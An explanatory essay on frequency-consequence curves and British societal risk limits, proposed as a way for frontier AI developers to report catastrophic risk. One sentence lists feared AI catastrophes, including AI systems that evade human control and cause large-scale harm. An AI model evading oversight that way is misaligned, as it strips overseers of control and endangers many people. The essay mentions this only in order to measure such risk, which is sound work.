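# Frequency-consequence curves and societal risk limits as a way to report catastrophic risk from AI

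## What a frequency-consequence curve shows

A frequency-consequence curve is a graph that shows, for each number of deaths N, the yearly frequency F of events that kill N or more people. Engineers usually call it an F-N curve. They draw these curves for activities such as running chemical plants, dams, railways and nuclear reactors, where serious accidents are rare but could kill many people. Regulators in some countries add a limit line to the graph, and they call risks above it intolerable or ask the operator to justify them.

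An event here means one accident and everything that follows from it, and N is the number of people it kills. The curve therefore depends on which deaths are counted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which estimated the danger from American nuclear power stations, included in its fatality graphs only people who would die soon after an accident. Its analysts wanted to compare reactors with fires and air crashes, for which they had no data on slower deaths. Including cancers that appear decades later would have produced a different curve for the same reactors.

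Write f(N) for the yearly frequency of events that kill exactly N people. The quantity on the vertical axis is the sum of these frequencies from N upward:

F(N) = f(N) + f(N+1) + f(N+2) + …

Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give the same sum for a list of accident scenarios. They order the scenarios by number of deaths, then add to each one's frequency the frequencies of all the worse ones to get its exceedance frequency.

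Cumulative frequencies are less sensitive to arbitrary choices about how to spread an estimate. Suppose an analyst thinks that a gas leak would kill about 100 people, once in 10,000 years. If she spreads her estimate evenly over 91 to 110 deaths instead of assigning it all to 100, f(100), the frequency of exactly 100 deaths, drops to a twentieth of what it was, although nothing about the plant has changed. F(50), the frequency of 50 or more deaths, stays the same. The cumulative frequency also answers the question residents and regulators tend to ask, which is how often something at least this bad will happen.

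An F-N curve can never rise as N increases. Every event that kills at least 101 people also kills at least 100, so F(101) cannot be larger than F(100). The difference between them is f(100), the frequency of events that kill exactly 100 people, which cannot be negative. An F-N curve that rises anywhere therefore contains a calculation error.

### One plant, four accidents

A hypothetical chemical plant stores a toxic gas next to a town. Its safety engineers have found four ways the plant could kill people.

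| Scenario | Deaths | Frequency per year | F: this many deaths or more, per year | Share of expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire in the loading bay | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001235 | 0.0030 |
| Pipe rupture | 20 | 2 in 10,000 | 0.000235 | 0.0040 |
| Tank leak that drifts over nearby streets | 100 | 3 in 100,000 | 0.000035 | 0.0030 |
| Tank burst with the wind toward the town | 500 | 5 in 1,000,000 | 0.000005 | 0.0025 |

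The fourth column is a running total of the frequencies, starting from the bottom row. Only the tank burst can kill 500, so F(500) is its frequency, 5 in a million. Only the leak and the burst kill 100 or more, and their frequencies add up to 3.5 in 100,000. Adding the pipe rupture gives 2.35 in 10,000, and adding the fire gives 1.235 in 1,000, or roughly one fatal accident of any size every 810 years.

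The curve is a staircase with four flat sections. It starts at N = 1 with F = 0.001235 and stays flat to N = 3, because no scenario kills only one or two people. It then drops to 0.000235 until 20, to 0.000035 until 100, and to 0.000005 until 500, where it ends. Definitions differ slightly, but only on the value at each drop. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* describes the curve in terms of accidents with "more than" N deaths, so on that definition the value at exactly 20 is 0.000035 instead of 0.000235.

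On ordinary graph paper with a vertical axis ten centimetres tall, the last step of this staircase would lie only 0.4 millimetres above the bottom edge, so the accident that worries the town most would be hard to tell apart from the axis. The curve is therefore drawn on logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios: the stretch from 10 to 100 deaths is as wide as the stretch from 100 to 1,000. On these axes, a rule such as "ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer" also plots as a straight line, which is why most limit lines are straight.

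The last column of the table multiplies each scenario's deaths by its frequency. The sum is the plant's expected deaths, 0.0125 a year, or one death every 80 years on average. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, points out that the expected number of deaths also equals the area under an F-N curve. For the invented plant, the sum of F over every N from 1 to 500 is 0.0125. This holds for areas measured on ordinary axes, but the printed curve uses logarithmic ones, so readers can't reliably judge expected deaths by looking at it.

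F is a rate and not a probability. Charles Sturt University's *Societal fatality risk levels* makes this explicit for its students: the vertical scale counts events per year and does not run from 0 to 1. With a single plant the distinction hardly shows. With a thousand identical plants, fatal accidents would come at 1.235 a year, and no probability can be larger than 1. To get from the rate to the chance of at least one such event in T years, use

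probability = 1 − exp(−F × T)

If events arrive independently at a constant average rate, exp(−FT) is the chance that none occurs in T years, and the formula subtracts this from 1 to give the chance of at least one. Over a working life of 40 years, the invented plant has a 4.8 percent chance of at least one fatal accident and a 0.14 percent chance of one that kills 100 or more people. Both are close to F times T, which is a good approximation of the probability as long as it is small. It is too large for the thousand plants, which together have a 71 percent chance of at least one fatal accident in a given year. The rate may also change over time, because plants age and managers may respond to a small fire by rebuilding the part that would have caused a large one.

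Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treat a frequency such as once in 200,000 years as the result of a thought experiment in which the same plant runs for millions of years and somebody counts the accidents. The number doesn't imply that anyone expects the plant to stand that long. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for that count and "probability" for a person's state of knowledge, including knowledge of what the count would be.

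A frequency-consequence curve can be drawn from recorded accidents, where there are enough to count, or from calculated ones. The two kinds of curve look the same but deserve quite different amounts of trust. *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*, written for the British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, draws its curves from fatal transport accidents between 1967 and 2001, and separates out the train accidents that automatic train protection could have prevented. The *Reactor Safety Study* had no such record, because none of the about 50 commercial reactors of the relevant type running in the United States had released a significant amount of radioactivity. Its analysts had to calculate how often chains of component failures would melt a reactor core.

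The height of a curve also depends on how many sources of risk it covers. That study's fatality curve for reactors covered 100 plants together, and the curve for one average plant would show frequencies a hundred times lower.

### Individual risk and societal risk

Individual risk is the yearly chance that the activity kills a particular person, or a person at a particular place. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* computes it as the probability of an accident times the probability that the accident kills that person. Dutch authorities calculate the risk at each place for a hypothetical person who stays there all year without protection. They then draw contours on a map through places with equal risk, whether or not anybody lives there.

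Societal risk concerns the number of people who die together. Suppose two identical tanks each have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of bursting and killing everyone within 300 metres. One has only a farmhouse with four people within that distance, and the other has apartment blocks with 2,000 residents. Everyone at both sites faces the same individual risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, so a rule about individual risk must treat the sites alike. Their F-N curves start at the same height, but the farmhouse curve stops at N = 4 while the apartment curve continues to N = 2,000, because a single accident there could kill all 2,000 residents.

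An F-N curve describes societal risk in the strict sense used by the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, which defines it by the number of people a single accident harms simultaneously. "Societal" is also used more loosely, without reference to a single event. TU Delft illustrates the societal perspective with a car that has a technical fault with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone. A thousand such cars would cause 0.01 deaths a year and 10 million would cause 100, though the risk from each car is the same. A hundred deaths a year is a good reason for a government to act, but they happen in separate crashes that kill a few people at most. The F-N curve for this car therefore starts very high at N = 1 and falls to almost nothing before N = 10.

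### Matrices, loss curves and dose targets

Many companies instead use a risk matrix, a table with classes of frequency along one side and classes of severity along the other. An analyst puts each accident scenario into a cell, and the cell's colour indicates whether the scenario needs attention. A matrix is quick to use and works with words like "unlikely" and "severe" when nobody has numbers. However, TU Delft notes that it generally ignores the cumulative effect of several possible events. The invented plant would fill four cells, and nobody would add up their frequencies. An analyst could also split the pipe rupture into ruptures of ten different pipes, each a tenth as frequent. Each might then fall into a lower frequency class, with a colour that signals less concern. The split would not change the F-N curve, because F(20) would still include all ten frequencies.

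Insurers use a close relative of the F-N curve, the loss exceedance curve, which has money on the horizontal axis. It is constructed the same way. TU Delft calls it an FD curve when the damage is in euros, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission printed a graph of property damage in dollars next to its graphs of deaths. But insurers often plot the total loss for a whole year, because their reserves have to cover the year's claims, so two storms in the same year that cost 50 million each count as 100 million. An F-N curve counts two accidents with 50 deaths each separately, never as one accident with 100.

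Nuclear regulators also use frequency-dose targets, which limit how often accidents may expose a person outside the site to a given dose of radiation. The higher the dose, the rarer the accidents must be. These targets resemble a limit line on an F-N graph, but the horizontal axis measures harm to one person. A release that gives one farmer a certain dose and a release that gives a whole city the same dose fall at the same point on that axis. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for the UK EPR, a British reactor design, therefore assesses the risk to an individual off the site separately from societal risk.

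### Where the curve came from

The practice of estimating how often a level will be exceeded is older than the F-N curve. Dutch engineers used to build dikes slightly higher than the last flood. As *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands* describes, after the flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people, they instead chose the height from the yearly probability that the water would reach the top, and policy eventually set the maximum probability at 1 in 10,000.

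A 1957 American report, WASH-740, estimated that a severe nuclear reactor accident could cause 3,400 deaths, but it offered little more than a poll of experts as evidence of how likely such an accident was. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes how the estimate continued to trouble the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed judging reactor designs and sites by a full range of accidents, each with its own probability. He drew a limit on a graph of accident probability against the amount of radioactive iodine released, and he bent the line downward for large releases because he believed that the public minds one large accident more than many small ones.

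Farmer's line is strictly a precursor to the F-N curve, though people often call it the first one. Its horizontal axis showed iodine releases rather than deaths, so somebody still had to work out how the releases would affect people. Beattie (1975) did so for the member of the public most at risk. The line also wasn't cumulative. Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) classed it as a density, which means that it assigns a frequency to releases of about a given size rather than to all releases of that size or larger.

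The *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400, made fatality curves famous. Led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it plotted the risk from 100 reactors on the same graph as the risks from air crashes, dam failures, fires and explosions. His team concluded that the non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. The comparison drew fierce criticism, partly over the uncertainty in the reactor curve. The method remained in use, although Wellock records that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected the study in 1979.

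Two years later Kaplan and Garrick provided a theoretical basis for the curve. A risk analysis, they say, asks what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. The answers for each scenario form a triplet of scenario, likelihood and damage, and they define risk as the complete set of triplets. The first three columns of the table for the invented plant are such a set. Sorting the triplets by damage and adding up the likelihoods, starting with the most damaging scenario, produces the staircase. Kaplan and Garrick then draw a smooth line through it, reasoning that a scenario such as "pipe break" covers breaks of many different sizes. They object to the common formula that risk is probability times consequence, because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap. Describing risk, they write, "takes a whole curve", or a family of curves where the frequencies themselves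 are uncertain.

Any such list can be criticized for leaving out scenarios the analysts failed to imagine. Kaplan and Garrick's answer was to add a row for all other scenarios and estimate its frequency from the fact that none of them has happened yet. The invented plant would then have a fifth row, and someone would have to justify its frequency and number of deaths. The row deserves more confidence when the record is long and closely resembles what comes next. A new technology has very little record to draw on, unlike a plant type with decades of operation.

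Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are in the second position. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists the catastrophes people fear from such models: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, terrorists who acquire biological weapons with a model's help, and AI systems that evade human control and cause large-scale harm. Any of these could kill a great many people in a single event.

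## What an expected-deaths figure leaves out

Suppose that one activity kills 10 people once every 10 years on average, and another kills a million people once every million years. Both average one death a year, so a report that gave only expected deaths would show the same number for both. Yet over 50 years, the first has a 99.3 percent chance of causing at least one accident, while the second has a 1 in 20,000 chance.

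The F-N curve of the ten-death activity is flat at 0.1 from N = 1 to N = 10 and then drops to zero. The other curve is flat at 0.000001 all the way to a million. On ordinary axes both are rectangles with an area of 1: 10 times 0.1, and 1,000,000 times 0.000001. As with the invented chemical plant, the area equals the expected deaths:

expected deaths per year = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …

This holds for every F-N curve because each scenario's frequency enters the sum once for every death it causes. A scenario that kills 20 people counts toward every value from F(1) to F(20) and none after that, so it adds 20 times its frequency to the sum, which is also its contribution to expected deaths. *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017) uses the continuous version, an integral of the exceedance function, to estimate the average number of deaths per year from influenza pandemics.

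Infinitely many curves have the same area, because lowering a curve on the left can offset extending it to the right. Reporting the standard deviation of yearly deaths, which measures how far single years stray from the average, helps a little. It is about 3 for the ten-death activity and 1,000 for the million-death one. TU Delft describes a proposal from a Dutch advisory committee on flood defences to add three standard deviations to expected deaths before comparing the total with a limit. But two numbers still can't determine the shape of a curve, and the standard deviation is hard to estimate when very large events are possible.

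### Power-law tails

For some hazards, the frequency of large events falls with their size roughly according to a power law:

F(N) = C × N^(−a)

C sets the height of the curve and the exponent a sets how fast it falls. On logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line with slope −a. Events with ten times the deaths are ten times rarer if a is 1, but only about three times rarer if a is 0.5.

A hypothetical hazard causes an event with 10 or more deaths once in 1,000 years and never causes a smaller one. Its largest possible event kills all 8 billion people alive. Requiring F(10) = 0.001 determines C, so only the exponent is left to choose.

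| Exponent a | F(10) per year | Events that kill a million or more | Expected deaths a year, ceiling of 8 billion | Expected deaths a year, ceiling of 80 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.001 | once in 32 billion years | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.001 | once in 100 million years | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | once in 320,000 years | 570 | 57 |

These totals come from adding up F(N), which for large ceilings is very close to

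expected deaths = 0.01 + C × (H^(1−a) − 10^(1−a)) / (1 − a)

H is the ceiling, and the 0.01 comes from the flat part of the curve between N = 1 and N = 10. When a = 1, C × ln(H/10) replaces the second term.

With a = 1.5, the exponent on H is negative, so the term containing this ceiling is close to zero. Events with 10 to 100 deaths account for about two-thirds of the total, and those with a million or more account for 0.3 percent, so an analyst could estimate the average accurately without knowing anything about the worst cases.

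With a = 1, every tenfold range of death tolls adds the same amount to the total, 0.023 expected deaths a year, so events that kill between 10 and 100 people contribute as much as events that kill between 100 million and a billion. There are almost nine such ranges between 10 and 8 billion deaths, and leaving out the top two lowers the total by about a fifth.

With a = 0.5, the largest events account for nearly all of the 570 expected deaths a year. Events with fewer than a million deaths contribute about 3 in total. Half of the 570 comes from an event that kills everyone, with a frequency of once in 28 million years, because the calculation counts any event that the formula would make larger as one that kills everyone. The total therefore depends heavily on the choice of ceiling. A ceiling 100 times lower gives a total 10 times lower, and without a ceiling the total would be infinite for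 any exponent of 1 or less.

The standard deviation depends on the ceiling for any exponent up to 2, a wider range than for the average. With a = 1.5, where the ceiling barely affects the average, the standard deviation is about 106 deaths a year under the ceiling of 8 billion and 34 under the ceiling of 80 million.

### Wars, terrorist attacks and epidemics

Most published fits put a below 1 for wars and epidemics and above 1 for terrorist attacks. Some researchers instead report the exponent of the density (the frequency of events of about a given size), which is a + 1, and others report a tail index, ξ, which is 1/a. The values below have been converted to a where necessary.

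*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analyzes 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, with battle deaths ranging from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, Clauset found a density exponent of 1.53, so a is about 0.53, very near the bottom row of the table. A statistical test could not distinguish these wars from random draws from the fitted law. If wars keep following this law, the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War over 100 years is 43 percent.

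Older and rougher data lead to a similar exponent. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts since the year 1 that killed more than 3,000 people, civilians included. Their tail index of about 1.5 corresponds to a = 0.67. Taken literally, this implies an infinite average, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than exist. They therefore rescaled the death counts so that the maximum, the world's population, became infinite, fitted a power-law tail to the rescaled data, and converted the result back. This hardly changes sizes far below the maximum, but it makes the fitted curve bend down near it. For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, scaled to today's population, the resulting average is 37 million deaths. The plain average of the recorded conflicts is 18 million, which is misleading because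 a sample of a few hundred will usually contain none of the rare wars that account for much of the true average.

Historical records of war deaths are unreliable. Cirillo and Taleb give the example of the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China. Historians attribute 13 million deaths to it, but that number could be ten times too high. To test how much such errors matter, Cirillo and Taleb refitted the curve to 100,000 copies of the data, each with up to a tenth of the larger conflicts randomly removed. The implied value of a stayed below 1 in more than 99 percent of the copies.

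It is less clear what should count as one event. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) gives density exponents of about 1.5 to 1.7 for the sizes of whole wars (a of about 0.5 to 0.7) and about 2.5 for the attacks and battles within a single war (a of about 1.5). Grouping battles into wars leaves the total number of deaths unchanged but moves them far to the right on the graph. An F-N curve for human conflict therefore means little unless its author defines what counts as one event.

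The frequency of extremely deadly wars also differs between civil and interstate wars. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) compared the two types year by year. They found that fighting in very large civil wars tends to die down, while interstate wars keep a persistent risk of further escalation, so fewer civil wars become extremely large. Curves based on battle deaths are too low for both types because they leave out most of the harm to civilians. Researchers still dispute whether large wars have become rarer since 1945. Clauset calculated that the relative peace since then would have to last about another century before it could be distinguished from chance.

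Terrorist attacks seem to have a steeper curve. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, analysed 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and reported a density exponent of 2.4 for those with 10 or more deaths, so a is about 1.4. They also tested whether the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest, were an outlier. After removing those attacks from the data, they fitted several tail models to many random resamples of the rest and estimated an 11 to 35 percent chance of at least one attack of that size in the period. The range is wide partly because the data could not rule out models whose tails eventually fall faster than a power law.

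White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, doubted how far such history can support forecasts. Between 1865 and 1901, three of ten American presidents were assassinated. A forecaster relying only on the record would have expected no assassinations in the next 40 years if writing in 1864, and five in the twentieth century if writing in 1902. Only one president was assassinated after 1901.

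For epidemics the exponent is probably below 1, but the evidence is weaker. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb applied their stretching method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC, each with more than 1,000 deaths. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people, but a few plagues raised the average to 4.9 million. They estimated a tail index of 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52. That gives an exponent of a = 0.62, but moving the tail index two standard errors either way gives exponents from about 0.4 to 1.7.

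Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve, fitted them at least as well as a power law. A log-normal has a finite average even without a ceiling on the death toll. When he simulated 72 epidemics from that distribution, they passed the same graphical checks that Cirillo and Taleb had offered as signs of an infinite average. The fitted power-law exponent also rose as he restricted the data to larger epidemics, as it would for a log-normal but not for a true power law. The power law fitted as well as the log-normal only for the 21 epidemics with more than 350,000 deaths.

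In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) avoided the ceiling by measuring an epidemic's intensity, which is its deaths per year as a share of the world's population. For epidemics between 1600 and 1945 they found an exponent of 0.71. This exponent supports the case for a heavy tail, but it can't be plotted directly on an F-N graph, because a long epidemic kills more people than a short one of the same intensity. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extend the estimate to a pandemic that kills most of humanity, and expect one in less than 12,000 years. Such a pandemic would be nearly a hundred times as intense as the 1918 influenza, the most extreme epidemic in their record, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that the straight line continues.

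### Whether the average is enough

The argument for publishing the curve has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Two activities can have the same expected deaths and different F-N curves.
2. Some decisions should come out differently for two such activities.
3. Nobody can tell the two activities apart from expected deaths alone.
4. Those decisions therefore require the curve, or something else with the same information.

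The first premise is arithmetic and the third follows from it, but the second can be challenged. A safety official might count every death equally, whether it happens in a one-car crash or alongside a million others. She would then judge an outcome only by how many people die, and an activity only by its expected deaths. Suppose she can fund only one of two safety measures. One would halve the frequency of the million-death accident, preventing 0.5 deaths a year on average. The other would make the ten-death accident happen once in 25 years instead of once in 10, preventing 0.6. She would choose the second, and seeing the risks on a graph should not change her choice.

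Governments act on this position. Cost-benefit analyses of Dutch flood defences value deaths in proportion to their number, as Jongejan (2008) notes in *How safe is safe enough?*, even though Dutch limits for industrial hazards are stricter on large accidents than proportionality would require. The average is also useful for comparing risks. Fan and colleagues estimate that influenza pandemics kill 720,000 people a year in expectation, mostly in rare and severe pandemics. Most years have no pandemic, but a health ministry can use this figure to compare the danger with diseases that kill people every year, which it couldn't do with a list of past disasters.

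Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, argues that when the tail exponent is below 1, nobody should base risk decisions on the expected average or on a point estimate. This doesn't answer the official, because his argument is about what people can estimate and her claim is about what matters. The average also exists once there is a ceiling on deaths, and Cirillo and Taleb compute one themselves. But his point does apply to anyone who gives her an average without showing where it came from.

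Suppose large accidents deserve no extra weight. A decision-maker who already knows the expected deaths under every option, and cares about nothing else, then learns nothing useful from the curve. But decision-makers rarely know those figures, because an option's effect often depends on the size of the event. The curve therefore has several uses even for people who don't mind large accidents more than small ones.

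If a town has 50 hospital beds, adding more saves nobody in an accident that injures 10 people but may save dozens in one that injures 100. To find out how many lives the extra beds would save, an emergency planner has to know how often accidents injure more than 50 people, and she can't get that from the average. Jongejan recommends that planners define preparedness partly by how often they will allow the emergency services to fall short. That frequency is a point on an exceedance curve with injured people instead of deaths on the horizontal axis. *Applications of Extreme Value Theory in Public Health* gives an estimate of this kind for 37 hospitals: a 0.37 percent chance in any month that daily emergency visits will jump by more than 1,000 from the same weekday a week earlier.

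**Insurance.** Suppose the law requires a million dollars in compensation per death. The two activities at the start of this section would then each cost an average of a million dollars a year, but after an accident the operator of the ten-death activity would owe 10 million dollars and the operator of the million-death activity would owe a trillion. No insurer could pay a trillion dollars, so the victims' families would go uncompensated. Insurers use the average to set premiums, but they need the rest of the curve to decide how much money to hold. Jongejan adds that where full insurance isn't available at a price equal to the expected loss, bearing the risk typically costs more than the expected loss. Cost-benefit analysis that uses only the average then leads to too little spending on safety.

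If a frontier AI developer published only an estimate of 570 expected deaths a year, readers could not tell whether it meant a steady toll of small accidents or a one in 28 million chance per year of killing everyone, plus some smaller disasters. Those two claims need different evidence. With the curve, readers can compare its left side with recorded accidents, ask what supports the right side, and redo the sum with another exponent or ceiling. They can also see which parts of the estimate experience could refute. Fifty years without an accident would be strong evidence against the estimate for the ten-death activity, since the chance of such a run is 0.7 percent if the estimate is right, but it would be almost no evidence about the million-death activity. The curve also shows how much of the total depends on the tail, though it doesn't make a doubtful tail more certain.

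**Limits on disasters as such.** A government may want to cap the frequency of events that would overwhelm the state, for example by requiring that accidents with a million or more deaths happen less than once in 10 million years. Expected deaths provide a partial check. Because an F-N curve never rises, N × F(N) can't exceed the area under it, so

F(N) ≤ expected deaths / N

An activity with one expected death a year can't kill a million people more often than once in a million years, but the average doesn't show how far below that rate the activity falls. Suppose a limit allows an event that kills a million people at most once in ten million years. An activity that kills ten people once a decade, and never more, meets the limit. An activity that kills a million people once in a million years exceeds it tenfold. Both average one death a year, so only the frequency-consequence curve shows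 which one complies.

One reason for such a cap, suggested by Clauset and colleagues, is that a war that kills 500,000 people is arguably worse than several smaller wars because it has larger indirect consequences. If those consequences include later deaths, analysts should in principle count them in N. But the usual data on wars include only battle deaths, and indirect effects can continue long after the fighting ends. Until somebody counts the later deaths too, a cap on very large events is a crude way to allow for them.

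### What the curve doesn't show

An F-N curve doesn't show who dies. For example, accidents at a gas plant might always hit the same street, while accidents involving a fleet of gas tankers could happen anywhere in the country. If both kill the same numbers of people equally often, their curves are identical, even though residents of the street face a far higher risk than anyone on the tankers' routes. TU Delft treats the fair distribution of harm as a separate question, measured by individual risk. Even together, the two measures don't distinguish workers who accepted the danger for pay from children in a nearby school.

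The curve also doesn't show when people die, and its frequencies hold only for the period chosen for it. Marani and colleagues found that the yearly number of epidemics varied ninefold over their record. They estimated that the chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza ranged from 0.27 to 1.9 percent a year across different periods since 1600. One average curve for all four centuries would have been wrong for most of them. AI changes every few months, so a curve of its risks would be of little use without a date.

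A frequency-consequence curve also leaves out the individual scenarios, because it adds their frequencies together. In the invented chemical plant with four possible accidents, F(100) was the combined frequency of a tank leaking and a tank bursting. An engineer who wants to lower F(100) has to know which of the two contributes more, and another plant could have exactly the same curve because of fires alone. Publishing the table of scenarios next to the graph easily fixes this.

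Finally, the horizontal axis shows only the number of deaths, not whether the survivors could recover. If an event kills 7.9 billion of 8 billion people, the remaining 100 million might rebuild, but if it kills all 8 billion, there will be no later generations. On a graph with two centimetres per factor of ten, these two events lie a tenth of a millimetre apart, and at equal frequency the second contributes 1.3 percent more to expected deaths than the first. Readers who think human extinction is a different kind of loss would need its frequency stated separately.

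## The British limit and how it is used

A regulator that judges a plant by its F-N curve must also decide how high the curve may go. In Britain this is mainly the job of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Its method grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on the level of risk from nuclear power that workers and the public should tolerate. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the method to all work activities HSE regulates.

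HSE distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People accept a risk when they are willing to take it more or less as it is. They tolerate a risk when they live with it to get some benefit, but expect whoever creates it to keep it under control and reduce it further where possible.

### Three regions of risk

HSE sorts risks into three regions. At the top are unacceptable risks, which the operator must reduce or stop creating, whatever the benefits. At the bottom are broadly acceptable risks, so small that it would be unreasonable to demand further spending as long as the existing precautions stay in place. Risks in the middle are tolerable only if the operator has made them as low as reasonably practicable, which British engineers shorten to ALARP. For individual risk, HSE puts the boundaries here:

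| Boundary | Yearly chance of death | HSE's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above this, for workers | 1 in 1,000 | About the most that any large group of workers ordinarily accepts |
| Unacceptable above this, for the public | 1 in 10,000 | About the average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
| Broadly acceptable below this, for both | 1 in 1,000,000 | About the risk of electrocution at home |

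The limit for workers reflects the risks people already tolerated. In the 1992 revision, HSE observed that only fishermen and some small groups, such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers, faced a risk of more than 1 in 1,000. It reasoned that the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower. Michael Barnes, who led a later inquiry into a power station at Hinkley Point, wanted 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, because it thought their operators could achieve it, but kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry in general.

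According to HSE, the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying. Some jobs in each industry, such as roofing, are more dangerous than the average, but these figures suggest that most workers are well below the limit. In practice, regulation therefore depends mostly on the ALARP test.

### What "reasonably practicable" requires

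The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and may leave out a safety measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. An operator therefore has to pay for some measures that would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

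Suppose the operator of the hypothetical chemical plant with four possible accidents could rule out the worst one, the tank burst that kills 500 people, by building a stronger tank. The burst accounts for 0.0025 expected deaths a year, or 0.1 over a working life of 40 years. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major-hazard sites, valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. Without discounting, the stronger tank would be worth £165,000. The guidance also mentions a suggestion that costs may reach ten times the benefits before they become grossly disproportionate. With that factor, the operator would have to build the tank if it cost up to £1.65 million.

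HSE has never fixed the factor. In its general principles for inspectors, HSE says that the factor should rise with the risk, so an operator just below the unacceptable region must be willing to spend more for the same reduction in risk than one near the bottom of the middle region. HSE doesn't consider whether the company can afford the measure, because it wants rich and poor firms to meet the same standard. In most cases, the inspector only compares the site with established good practice, and asks for explicit calculations if that doesn't settle the matter.

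### From Canvey Island to 50 deaths

The individual limits are the same for a farmhouse next to a gas tank as for a block of flats next to one, although an accident could kill many more people in the flats. HSE therefore added a separate criterion in 2001 for accidents that kill many people at once. If an accident at a major industrial site could kill 50 or more people, HSE regards the risk as intolerable when the estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE proposed the criterion particularly for cases where society has some choice about accepting the hazard, such as a chemical site that continues to operate next to a housing estate.

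The frequency comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where HSE had studied whether the industrial installations could cause a major accident affecting people living nearby. HSE says the safety improvements that followed reduced the calculated chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The frequency is therefore based on a political judgment about one place rather than a theory of how much risk a society should bear.

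HSE also compared Canvey with two other dangers. The Thames Barrier's designers had to keep the chance of a freak tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year. The predicted chance of an air crash in Britain killing 500 or more people was also 1 in 1,000 a year. From these rough comparisons, HSE concluded that 1 in 1,000 a year was perhaps the highest chance of a major disaster that society would tolerate when it had little choice, and that 1 in 5,000 was a better aim.

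In its 1991 study of the transport of dangerous goods, the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances, which advised HSE's parent commission, took the second Canvey report to mean that a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of 500 deaths was just tolerable. It plotted this as a point on an F-N graph and drew a line with slope −1 through it. It then applied the line to other ports and to road and rail routes, so that nobody along a route would live with a higher societal risk than the people of Canvey.

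All three versions share a frequency, but the size of the accident differs:

| Version | Size of accident | Yearly frequency |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's account of Canvey | More than 1,500 casualties | 1 in 5,000 |
| Advisory committee, 1991 | 500 deaths | 1 in 5,000 |
| HSE's criterion, 2001 | 50 deaths | 1 in 5,000 |

The Canvey figure and the committee's may agree, since casualties can include the injured, but the committee's figure doesn't agree with the 2001 criterion. On a line with slope −1, the committee's point allows accidents with 50 or more deaths once in 500 years, ten times as often as the 2001 criterion does. When HSE introduced the criterion, it cited both Canvey and the committee's endorsement in support, but it didn't explain the factor of ten.

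The 2001 criterion of 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 is considerably stricter than the level the committee inferred from the Canvey report, so it would be wrong to present it as the risk that ministers accepted at Canvey. It may be stricter because it is mainly for hazards that society can refuse. HSE wrote in 1992 that society might reasonably demand a lower risk in such cases.

### From a point to a line

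A limit set at a single number of deaths can miss much larger accidents. Suppose the only possible accident at a site would kill 5,000 people and is expected once in 6,000 years. The site's F(50) is 1 in 6,000 per year, so it meets the criterion, even though the accident would kill 100 times the threshold of 50 people. HSE needs a limit for every number of deaths to catch such cases.

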